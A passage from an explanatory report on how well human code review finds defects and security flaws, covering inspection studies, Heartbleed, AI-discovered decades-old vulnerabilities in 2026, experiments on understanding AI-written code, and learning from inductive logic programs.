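The best result comes from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements. Teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, at about four times the speed Fagan suggests for systems programming. The two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later tests found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections found 82 percent of the known errors. About half of the errors found by the inspections were logic errors, mostly things the programmers had left out. In a systems project,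 design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

Both figures probably overstate how well inspection works. The totals leave out errors that nobody ever found, and the figures combine two inspections, so reading the code alone found a smaller share. Fagan also warns that IBM's results can't represent every situation.

### Does slower reading find more?

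*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) tested the effect of reading speed using two sets of data, with 371 and 246 programs. The programs came from the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own designs and code, and also record the time they spend on each step and the defects they introduce and remove.

Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for the developers' ability and other differences in how they worked. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews.

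Nobody assigned reading speeds at random, so some unmeasured difference between slow and fast reviews could still explain part of the effect. The developers were also reviewing small programs they had just written, so the result doesn't show how much an outsider would find at the same speed. The developers knew what they had intended, which an outsider would have to work out, but they were also likely to repeat any misunderstanding that had caused a defect.

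Research on teams has found similar results. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used data from several hundred inspections at Bell Labs and from later testing to relate inspection effort per thousand lines of code to how well the inspections worked.

Recommended speeds range from 100 to 500 lines an hour. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* allows up to 500, but advises giving a reviewer about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. Some practitioners consider 500 lines an hour far too fast and prefer 100 to 200. The case study found fewer defects per line when reviewers had more code to read. This could happen even if reviewers found defects just as quickly at first. A reviewer who finds five defects in the first hour and hardly any after that will find fewer per line in a long review than in a short one, even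 if the code is equally bad.

### What would it take to read a million lines?

The basic calculation is simple:

hours of reading = lines ÷ lines per hour × readers × passes

In this estimate, every reader reads the whole system on every pass. At 200 lines an hour, one reader needs 5,000 hours to read 1,000,000 lines once. If people can concentrate on this for four hours a day, as Fagan's limit on meetings suggests, and work 220 days a year, they can read for 880 hours a year. One pass would then take about five years and eight months.

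| Lines per hour | One reader, one pass | Years at 880 hours a year | Two readers, two passes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 hours | 11.4 | 40,000 hours |
| 125 | 8,000 hours | 9.1 | 32,000 hours |
| 200 | 5,000 hours | 5.7 | 20,000 hours |
| 500 | 2,000 hours | 2.3 | 8,000 hours |

A full inspection by Fagan's method takes much longer. At his speeds for systems programming, each member of the team would spend 8,000 hours preparing and about 6,700 in meetings. For four people, that comes to almost 59,000 hours, not counting the time to correct errors. At two meetings a day, a single team would need seven and a half years for the meetings. Fagan counts only statements, so a system with many comments and blank lines would take somewhat less time.

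These totals are large but not impossible. Twenty people could split the million lines and finish one pass at 200 lines an hour in 63 working days. A company with an important system might consider the cost reasonable, but it would get less for its money than it might expect from the number of hours.

Dividing the code means each person reads only a twentieth of it. If a mistake lies in how two functions work together, as in the online shop example, different people may each read one and approve it. At 20 lines per function, the system has 50,000 functions, which form about 1.25 billion pairs. The functions in almost all of these pairs are unrelated, but if even one pair in ten thousand needs checking, that makes 125,000 pairs. At five minutes each, checking them would add more than 10,000 hours, twice the time for the original reading.

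One person reading everything would avoid the division, but would probably have forgotten much of the early code by the end.

The code would also change during the reading. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour for 20 hours a week covers 4,000 lines. If programmers change more than that each week, which is only 0.4 percent of the system, the reader can't keep up with the changes. Twenty readers could keep up with 80,000 changed lines a week, but they would have no time for the rest of the system. A company could freeze the code until the reading was finished, though few could go without changes for long.

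Finally, even after all those hours, reviewers find only some of the flaws. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites an estimate of 5 to 10 vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in every 10,000 lines of custom-built Java applications. If that held for a system of a million lines, it would contain 500 to 1,000. A reader who found half of them would leave 250 to 500. If each new pass found half of what remained, it would take nine passes, or 45,000 hours, to get down to one or two. The cited estimate is rough, and assuming that every pass finds half is optimistic, because a flaw that one reader misses is probably hard for the next reader to see too.

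### How many security flaws do reviewers find?

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues tested code reviewers by hiring 30 developers to check a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Two of the types let an attacker insert harmful commands into a page or a database query, and the third lets an attacker trick a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user didn't intend.

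None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective, so years of experience wouldn't have been a reliable way to choose the best reviewers. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report anything suspicious. That willingness might be useful in an audit, but somebody would have to check the extra reports.

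The test was easier than a real audit in some ways, because the application was small and the developers knew they were doing a security review. Reviewers often focus on other things. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 developers, of whom 105 worked on systems where security mattered. Only 9 mentioned security when asked what they focus on in code review. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider it. Some of the 111 may have taken security for granted the first time, or given the answer they thought they should the second time, but there is no way to tell which from the survey.

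An earlier experiment led by Braz tested the effect of such a reminder on developers reviewing code that accepted input without checking it properly. Many who missed the flaw at first could find it once they knew it was there, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but hadn't been looking for that kind of problem. Even after the warning, 60 participants still couldn't find it. Developers were about seven times more likely to notice the flaw when it allowed a well-known attack on a database than when the code failed to check the limits of a number. How familiar an error looks seems to matter a great deal, as familiarity did in the experiments on beacons and programming plans.

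Changing how reviewers see their job may not be enough to change what they notice. In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers encouraged 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before reviewing code, but this made no significant difference. The developers paid attention to security only intermittently, and different developers noticed different things.

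Everyday code review at software companies is also much less thorough than Fagan's inspections. Usually a colleague reads a proposed change and comments on it before it becomes part of the system. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI coding agents should replace human inspection, describes research in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the author's intentions. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. Reviews did help people share knowledge and kept the code easier to maintain, so they may improve a team's understanding of its code more than the code's correctness.

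*SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related review comments, cites a finding that only 1 percent of review comments on Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, concerned security. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, since reviewers may not have been looking for security flaws or there may have been few to find.

It also describes a study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects. Projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. Careful projects may also be safer for other reasons, such as better testing. Still, the result fits the idea that additional readers miss many of the same flaws, and it gives a company little reason to expect that doubling the readers will halve the flaws.

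### How long flaws last in open code

Experiments on reviewers last minutes or hours, but open-source software provides evidence over years, because anyone may read the code and researchers can often work out when a flaw first appeared. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from GitHub, found that a vulnerability typically went undetected for just over four years (218 weeks). Developers then typically took 4.4 weeks to release a fix.

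GitHub's method probably exaggerates the delay. Notices about flaws often list every version up to a certain number as affected, even if nobody has checked the oldest ones. But *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) reports a similar delay for 201 vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries. The median time between the version that introduced a flaw and the version that fixed it was 4.18 years. These figures can also be too low, because they leave out undiscovered flaws.

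According to *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), the average lifespan of vulnerabilities rose by 85 percent in recent years, although open-source communities put in more effort. Better searching could explain part of this rise, because when people start finding ten-year-old flaws, the average age at discovery goes up even as the code gets safer.

### Heartbleed

One of the three libraries was OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their connections. In 2014 it became the best-known example of publicly readable code with a serious mistake in it.

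OpenSSL had a feature called a heartbeat, with which one computer checks that another is still connected. The first sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The programmers forgot to check that the stated length was correct. This Python program imitates the mistake:

```python
memory = "tea" + "user: ana, password: rain7"

def reply(claimed_length):
    return memory[0:claimed_length]

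print(reply(3))
print(reply(29))
```

The message is "tea", and the rest of `memory` is private information stored next to it. The program returns `tea` when given the correct length, 3, but also returns Ana's password when given a length of 29. In OpenSSL, a single request could expose up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the secret keys that protect its connections.

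A German programmer, Robin Seggelmann, had contributed the feature, and another OpenSSL developer reviewed it before adding it at the end of 2011. Both missed the error. OpenSSL released the code in a new version in March 2012. A Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April 2014. The fix was a few lines of code that made the program ignore messages whose stated length was too large.

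Heartbleed was caused by a missing length check. Every line of the faulty code does something sensible, so a reader who checks only whether each line works may approve all of them. Most of the logic errors in Fagan's Aetna example were also omissions, and his checklists ask about things a programmer might have forgotten. A reviewer who asked "Where does this length come from, and who checks it?" would have had a good chance of catching the bug.

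Heartbleed was found relatively quickly, about two years after its release. The median for flaws in the three encryption libraries was twice as long. People remember Heartbleed as a failure of open code because of the damage it could do.

### Old flaws found in 2026

In 2026, AI models found many flaws that were much older. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem, according to MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*. In a more technical account, Anthropic says that many of the other flaws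 the model found were ten or twenty years old.

*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites, had existed for decades before researchers found them, partly with an OpenAI model. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. In October, governments from the US to Japan urged companies to fix them, and some Wikipedia services went offline until their operators could patch them. Security researchers had previously been sceptical of AI reports of flaws because many had turned out to be false alarms or minor problems.

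The best-documented case is a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces it to a length that was miscalculated in April 2008. In November 2010, programmers carried the same mistake into newer code. While a computer is starting up over a network, an attacker can send it error messages too large for the space set aside for them, and may be able to run their own program before the operating system loads. The project rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

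Google's security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a Gemini-based system that checks and filters possible flaws before an engineer sees them. An internal Anthropic model found it separately in early September, using only the code. The model also wrote a fix and tests, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending the fix to the project.

| Software | What people use it for | Age of the flaw | AI involved |
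|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Running computers, including firewalls | 27 years | Claude Mythos Preview |
| EDK II | Starting up computers | 18 years | Gemini models and, separately, an internal Anthropic model |
| FFmpeg | Playing and converting video | 16 years | Claude Mythos Preview |
| PHP (two flaws) | Running websites | Decades | An OpenAI model, in part |

These cases show that a serious flaw can survive for decades in important, openly available code. They can't show what share of flaws human readers miss, because the flaws that reviewers catch early rarely make the news.

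### Had anyone looked?

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that open code is safer because many people can examine it. ServerWatch's *Do More Eyeballs Mean More Secure Code?* (2020) calls this one of the basic theories behind open source, and reports doubts from Fortify, a company that sells security software. Code can be available without anyone having read it, so the old flaws are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* says it is very unlikely that a library has never had a flaw, and suggests that nobody may have examined the libraries with no known flaws.

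The EDK II case partly supports this reply. The package containing the flaw had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. Thousands of companies depended on the code, and each could reasonably have assumed that someone else was looking after it.

But people had looked at this code fairly recently. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and several projects had tested it automatically with unusual input. Researchers had also announced nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024. The code that contained Heartbleed had a reviewer too. So a lack of readers explains only some of these cases. In the others, people read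 the code and missed the mistake.

The chance that people find a flaw is the chance that someone carefully reads the code that contains it, multiplied by the chance that a careful reader notices it. If people carefully read 30 percent of a system and notice half of the flaws in what they read, they will find 15 percent of all its flaws. Paying for more reading can raise the share they read to 100 percent, but they still won't find more than half of the flaws unless they get better at noticing them or several readers notice different ones. Publishing the code doesn't by itself change how much of it people read carefully or how many flaws they notice.

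Publishing code lets outsiders look for flaws in it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how the company's model found a vulnerability in a project the company doesn't own, using only the code. Anyone could have found it from the same code at any time since 2008.

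## How well do people understand code that an AI wrote for them?

Someone who asks an AI for a function knows what they asked for and may have read, corrected and run the result, so they know more about it than a reviewer who opens the file for the first time. But in the two experiments that tested people on their own programs, those who had used an AI to write the code understood it less well than those who had written it themselves. Other experiments measured different things, and some found no clear difference.

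### Finding planted errors

For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program unaided, wrote another with help from an AI chat, and only read the description of the third problem. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition. They didn't mention that a test of understanding would follow, so that nobody would study the code more than usual.

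Participants kept working until their programs passed a set of tests. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program, for example by changing a plus to a minus or increasing a number by one. Participants looked for the errors by reading the code. The third program, which they had not seen before, had five errors.

| | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
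| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for task, order and skill | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked places that weren't errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

In the adjusted times, people needed 28 percent longer per error in the program they had written with AI than in their own. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the true figure could be close to zero or much larger. The disadvantage with unseen code is much clearer. Two of the three unseen programs also came from a language model, so an unfamiliar machine style can't be the main reason for that disadvantage. Participants seem to have learned something about the code they wrote with AI by requesting it, judging it and getting it to work. One participant mistakenly thought a person had written the unseen program and said this made it easier.

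Some of the authors' advantage came from remembering the text. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 percent of the errors they found in their own programs, and for 34 percent in the AI-assisted ones. A person who remembers typing `<=` will notice `<` without working out what the line does. Memory doesn't help when the original was wrong, because the author would remember the mistake as the right version. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how good people are at finding bugs in their own code.

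The AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. Searching for errors took only half a minute longer, so someone would have to search the program about 20 times to lose the ten minutes saved. But participants also missed more errors with the AI, roughly one more for every three programs. Few seem to have used the saved time for checking. Screen recordings showed that about as many people ran the program and its tests with the AI as without it, and ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

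Oertel and colleagues also looked at how people had used the AI. Those who kept more of the code it wrote, and those who copied more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find errors. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who copy may differ in other ways from people who don't.

### Questions about one's own program

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues used a longer task, asking 54 computer science students to build a web page with a game like noughts and crosses. Players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. Half the students had an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

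The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own programs, seeing only the code snippets included in the questions. A language model had tailored the questions to each program, and the researchers checked samples from both groups for mistakes and differences in difficulty.

| Question | Correct, agent | Correct, chatbot |
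|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if it changed in this way? | 74% | 75% |

The average across the four types is about 67 percent for the agent group and 84 percent for the chatbot group. The gap is widest on recognising one's own snippet, where guessing would give 50 percent. That is mostly a test of memory, and people are likely to recognise lines they typed better than lines they didn't. The third row is more worrying, because students could see the code and still chose the wrong purpose more than a third of the time.

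There was no difference on the fourth type of question, which is closest to what someone needs to know before changing a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students who used the agent knew how their page behaved without knowing the code. If the second explanation is right, those students could describe their page but might have trouble repairing it.

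### Why the result of the second task reverses

The students then had 20 minutes to add another way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone now had the chatbot instead of the agent, so nobody could have the agent write the code. The students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 points higher than the others on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

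Their weaker understanding could still have held them back, because they also started from better programs. It is easier to add a new way of winning to a game that can already detect a win. The scoring made this matter even more, since students automatically lost points for several of the additions if their game had no way to detect a win at all. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each influence contributed:

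| How using the agent affected the second score | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Through a better first program | +18 |
| Through weaker understanding | −20 |
| In any other way (not statistically significant) | +7 |
| Overall, after rounding (not statistically significant) | +4 |

Without the 18 points from the better first program, the agent group would be about 14 points behind. This is why the result reverses when the researchers control for initial success. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

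The 14-point estimate of the harm is probably too high, because the students being compared differed in ability. Students of all abilities tended to produce a good first program with the agent, but mainly the stronger students did so with the chatbot. Comparing students whose first programs were equally good therefore means comparing ordinary students from the agent group with strong ones from the chatbot group, who would probably have done better at the second task anyway. The model adjusts for students' scores on a 12-question quiz about web programming, but such a short quiz can't capture all the differences in ability. It is safer to conclude that the agent gave students a clear lead in the first task, and that most of that lead disappeared once they had to write the code themselves.

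The students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but on average they still preferred the agent to the chatbot for future tasks.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percent of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report a 17 percent difference. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

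The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. Similarly, five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they did well on their own programs because they had already made mistakes there and knew where to look.

Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding. For *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an existing 3,818-line sports application, the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. On questions about the application, they scored 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, the 21 participants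 in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, but those who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it.

| Study | People | What researchers tested | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Finding errors in one's own program | 80% found, against 88.5% |
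| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Questions about one's own program | About 67% correct, against 84% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Knowledge of a new library | 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Questions about an existing application | No clear difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Comprehension, and applying it to new tasks | No major difference |

The last two studies are also the smallest, and an experiment with 15 people can easily miss a moderate effect. Qiao and colleagues measured a difference in the same direction as the larger studies, but it was only 4 percent of the available points. Their students always worked without Copilot first, so by the second set of questions they had spent another half hour with the application. That extra time could have raised their scores and hidden some harm from using Copilot.

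The subject of the questions probably matters too. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that the student or the agent had just written, while Qiao and colleagues asked about code that existed before the student or Copilot started work. Working without Copilot gave students a reason to explore that existing code, but half an hour isn't long for nearly 4,000 lines, and they answered only about half the questions correctly with or without Copilot.

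People also used the tools differently. In Balepur and colleagues' study, 79 percent of requests to the agent just copied the requirements. In Shen and Tamkin's study, seven people asked the assistant only about concepts and never for code.

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked. Twelve people had the AI write or debug most of their code, and the average quiz scores in their three groups ranged from 24 to 39 percent. Another twelve asked about concepts, or asked for explanations as well as code, and their groups averaged 65 to 86 percent. Weighted by group size, these twelve averaged about 69 percent, compared with 67 percent for people who worked without AI, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. So the people who asked about concepts or asked for explanations seem to have done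 about as well as those without AI.

Qiao and colleagues noticed a similar split. On average, students who scored higher on comprehension with Copilot went back from writing code to looking at it about 11 times, and lower-scoring students about twice. Neither study assigned people to a way of working, so capable or curious people may both check more and understand more. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants to question the AI about every piece of code before accepting it.

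Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments from outside programming that come closer to such a test. Grinschgl and colleagues found that people who let a tool remember things for them did better at a task but worse in a surprise memory test afterwards. When people knew about the test in advance, this harm almost disappeared, even if they had to use the tool. Oertel and colleagues' participants didn't expect a test of understanding, and only 16 percent of Balepur and colleagues' students expected to have to extend their programs. Developers might learn more from the same tools if they know they will be repairing the code next month, but perhaps not if they expect an AI to repair it.

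### Do AI explanations close the gap?

An AI can also explain code, which in principle could make up for the reader not having written it. A language model asked about the 60 in `serial_to_date` would probably give the right reason, because people have written about Excel's error for decades. If the 60 had come from a decision at one company's meeting, the model's explanation would only be a guess, but it might sound just as convincing.

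*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested AI explanations of code with 20 computer science students. The students read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines. While reading three of them, they could ask Google's chatbot Gemini anything. They then answered four questions about each program without Gemini, with the code still on the screen.

White and colleagues also measured mental effort. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button on feeling it. People respond more slowly when a task takes more of their attention. Responses were 11.2 percent slower in the AI condition, even excluding the times when students were typing. The difference was about 13 percent while students were reading and 7 percent during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. Yet students' own ratings of effort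 and difficulty didn't change significantly.

Their understanding didn't measurably change either. They averaged 3.22 correct answers out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. But these questions were a poor test of whether explanations help, because about half the time students got all four right, which left no room to improve.

White and colleagues think the students had to follow the code while also checking what Gemini told them about it. Switching between the code and a second monitor may have added to the work. They suggest that responses stayed slow during the questions because students had relied on Gemini and formed a weaker mental model of the program. But slower responses can also mean that someone is thinking harder about the code, which might help them remember it. Harder questions would be needed to tell these two explanations apart.

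Most students used the explanations as an overview while reading the code, but about a quarter largely read them instead of the code. One student said they had spent longer on the AI's wordy answers and missed important information that was clear in the code.

Other studies have reported benefits. Yan and colleagues (2024) built Ivie, a tool that puts short explanations next to code an AI has just generated, and Qiao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can help people understand newly written programs. Oertel and colleagues describe a study by Chou and colleagues in which a diagram of an AI-written project drew 16 developers' attention to how its parts were connected. Both tools show people information while they work, whereas White and colleagues' students had to think of a question, type it and read a long reply on another screen. It is plausible that the tools' approach helps,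 while asking questions on a separate screen uses up as much attention as it saves.

To close the gap, though, an explanation would have to help readers understand the code as well as if they had written it themselves, which is harder than just improving their understanding. Balepur and colleagues' agent summarised its changes and showed students which lines it had edited, but those students still did worse than the ones who wrote more of their own code. Students also don't necessarily ask for explanations when they could. In Qiao and colleagues' study, 10 of the 15 students said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, and several had used it mainly to produce code.

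People who ask for explanations don't always understand more, either. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two people who had the AI write code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent, the best score of any group. But the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain their code averaged 64 percent, about the same as those who copied the requirements into their requests. These groups are tiny, and many students in the second study did both. Some people may ask for explanations because they want to understand the details, and others because they are already confused.

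An explanation can also make an error harder to see. If an AI describes the altered sorting function, which ignores the last number in the list, as an ordinary bubble sort, both the familiar look of the code and the description give the reader reason to believe that it works. An experiment on explanations should therefore include some wrong ones and measure how often readers notice. With only correct explanations, a reader who believed everything would score as well as one who checked.

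### A chip routine that engineers couldn't explain

Most of these experiments used students, but professionals reportedly have similar trouble. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an interview with Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had looked at an AI-written kernel with engineers at OpenAI. A kernel in this sense is a routine that runs on a graphics chip and has to use the hardware as efficiently as possible. This one was for running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Nanos, the engineers knew a great deal about the hardware and the ideas behind the system but had no idea what the kernel did, even when they went through it line by line.

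Nanos didn't think this was a serious problem, because the AI tests the kernels, and they give correct results and run fast.

This is one observer's impression of what the engineers understood, and nobody tested them. The engineers may not have been kernel specialists, and kernels are hard to read even when people write them, because the code follows the chip's layout more than the logic of the calculation. To find out how much of the difficulty came from the AI, someone would have to show the same engineers a comparable kernel written by a person.

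If the account is accurate, the engineers' problem also differs from the one in the experiments. The students could probably have understood their short programs with more time but hadn't needed to, whereas the engineers were apparently looking at the code and still couldn't follow it. Asking developers to review AI-written code more carefully might solve the students' problem, but it wouldn't solve the engineers' unless they also learned how such code works or got the AI to write it more plainly.

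### From short tasks to large systems

All these experiments used small amounts of code. Oertel and colleagues' participants wrote single functions, and White and colleagues' longest programs had about 70 lines. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the main file from agent users averaged 125 lines. Qiao and colleagues' application was larger, but each new feature took only 70 or 80 lines. One person could read any of these programs in an hour or so. The experiments therefore show how AI affects one person's grasp of a small program, but don't measure cognitive debt in a team that shares a large system.

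The tests also came within minutes or at most a couple of hours of the coding. Part of authors' advantage comes from remembering their own text, and that memory will fade. After a year, a program someone wrote and a program they had an AI write might seem almost equally unfamiliar. Or the author might still remember why they chose the design, while someone who accepted an AI's design may never have known the reasons for it. Researchers could settle this by testing the same people again after six months.

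It is unclear how far the results apply to experienced developers. Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly working developers, and those with seven or more years of experience also scored lower with AI than without it. In Oertel and colleagues' study, people who rated their programming skill higher found errors faster, but those with more years of professional experience were slightly slower when other factors were equal.

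The AI models were also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Oertel and colleagues used a small model that got the grade calculator wrong on the first attempt in all ten trials, so participants had to notice the fault and get it corrected. A better model would have solved the problem at once and given them less reason to read the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could also improve understanding, if they write code closer to what developers expect. Shen and Tamkin think people would learn even less with an agent than with a chat assistant, because they wouldn't have to think about what to ask.

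As an AI does more of the work, people become more like Oertel and colleagues' participants when they read the program they hadn't seen before. If agents write a million lines, nobody will have requested most of the functions individually, corrected them or watched them fail. The participants had an easier task, because they read a single short function and were given a description of exactly what it should do. People who read a large synthesized system will often also have to work out what the code should do.

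## Can people learn from programs found by automated search?

In an automated search, people may supply only examples of right and wrong answers, and the machine may find a method nobody had thought of. Several experiments have tested whether people can learn from programs found this way, using short ones produced by inductive logic programming. This is a favourable case because the technique produces readable rules, which other kinds of search may not.

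### How examples become rules

An inductive logic programming system starts with examples and background facts. As Cropper and Dumančić (2020) explain in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, it then searches for rules that cover as many of the right examples and as few of the wrong ones as possible. Suppose the background facts describe a family:

```prolog
father(jake, alice).    mother(matilda, alice).
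father(jake, john).     mother(alice, ted).
father(john, harry).
```

The first fact means that Jake is Alice's father. The system has to learn a relation called `p`, which holds between Jake and Harry and between Matilda and Ted, but not between John and Harry. It could try rules like these:

| Candidate rule for `p(X, Y)` | Jake and Harry (should be true) | Matilda and Ted (should be true) | John and Harry (should be false) |
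|---|---|---|---|
| X is the father of Y | False | False | True |
| X is the father of Y's father | True | False | False |
| X is a parent of Y's parent | True | True | False |

Only the last candidate fits all three examples. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, it looks like this:

```prolog
p(X, Y) :- p1(X, M), p1(M, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". So `p` is the relation between a grandparent and a grandchild. The background facts don't include a parent relation, so the system invented a helper, `p1`, to represent it. Without the helper, the program would need four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. A program for great-grandparents would need eight rules without the helper and three with it.

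Three examples aren't enough to determine the rule, since "X is Jake or Matilda" fits them too. There are also infinitely many possible rules unless someone restricts them, for example by limiting how many conditions a rule can have. Some systems start with a rule that covers too much and make it more specific, while others start with a specific rule and make it more general. Cropper and Dumančić show that such a system could find quicksort, a standard sorting method, from a few sorted and unsorted lists and some basic list operations.

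### Michie's test

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as the rules above. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the examples alone. An explanation that people merely find convincing doesn't meet this standard.

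Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first experimental demonstration that people can learn from such programs in 2018. They turned the grandparent problem into an invented chemistry problem, so that nobody could rely on knowing about families, and gave it to 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog. Twenty-two first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. This group then answered seven questions about new cases, saw the four rules that a system called Metagol had learned, and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first.

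| Group | Average score out of 7 without the rules | Average score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21, leaving out the one who succeeded) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules straight away (21) | Not tested | 4.33 |

Practice may explain some of the first group's improvement, but the second group also scored much higher than 1.76 without having taken the test before. The low starting score probably exaggerates the benefit, though. Five questions were true or false and two had four possible answers, so random guessing would score 3 on average. Students could also answer "don't know", and many presumably did, which would have lowered the starting score. A score of 4.33 is a more modest improvement when compared with 3.

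Students only had to apply the rules to answer the questions, which is a form of tracing. The questions didn't test whether students could change the program safely.

### Do names and helper rules make a difference?

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave 78 students four family programs, for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs used the names `father` and `mother` in half of the design and `q1` and `q2` in the other half. Students scored higher with meaningful names on all four programs, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This fits the evidence that experienced readers use names as beacons in human-written code.

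The helper rule made no difference overall. It may have helped with the great-grandparent program, where it removed the most rules, but only when the names were meaningless and students hadn't yet had to think of a name for the relation.

Students who correctly named the relation also answered more questions correctly. For the ancestor program, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Recognising the relation may have saved them from tracing the rules, or stronger students may have been better at both naming the relation and answering the questions.

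The ancestor program was the hardest of the four, although it has only four rules. Two define `p1` as before, and the others are:

```prolog
p(X, Y) :- p1(X, Y).
p(X, Y) :- p1(X, M), p(M, Y).
```

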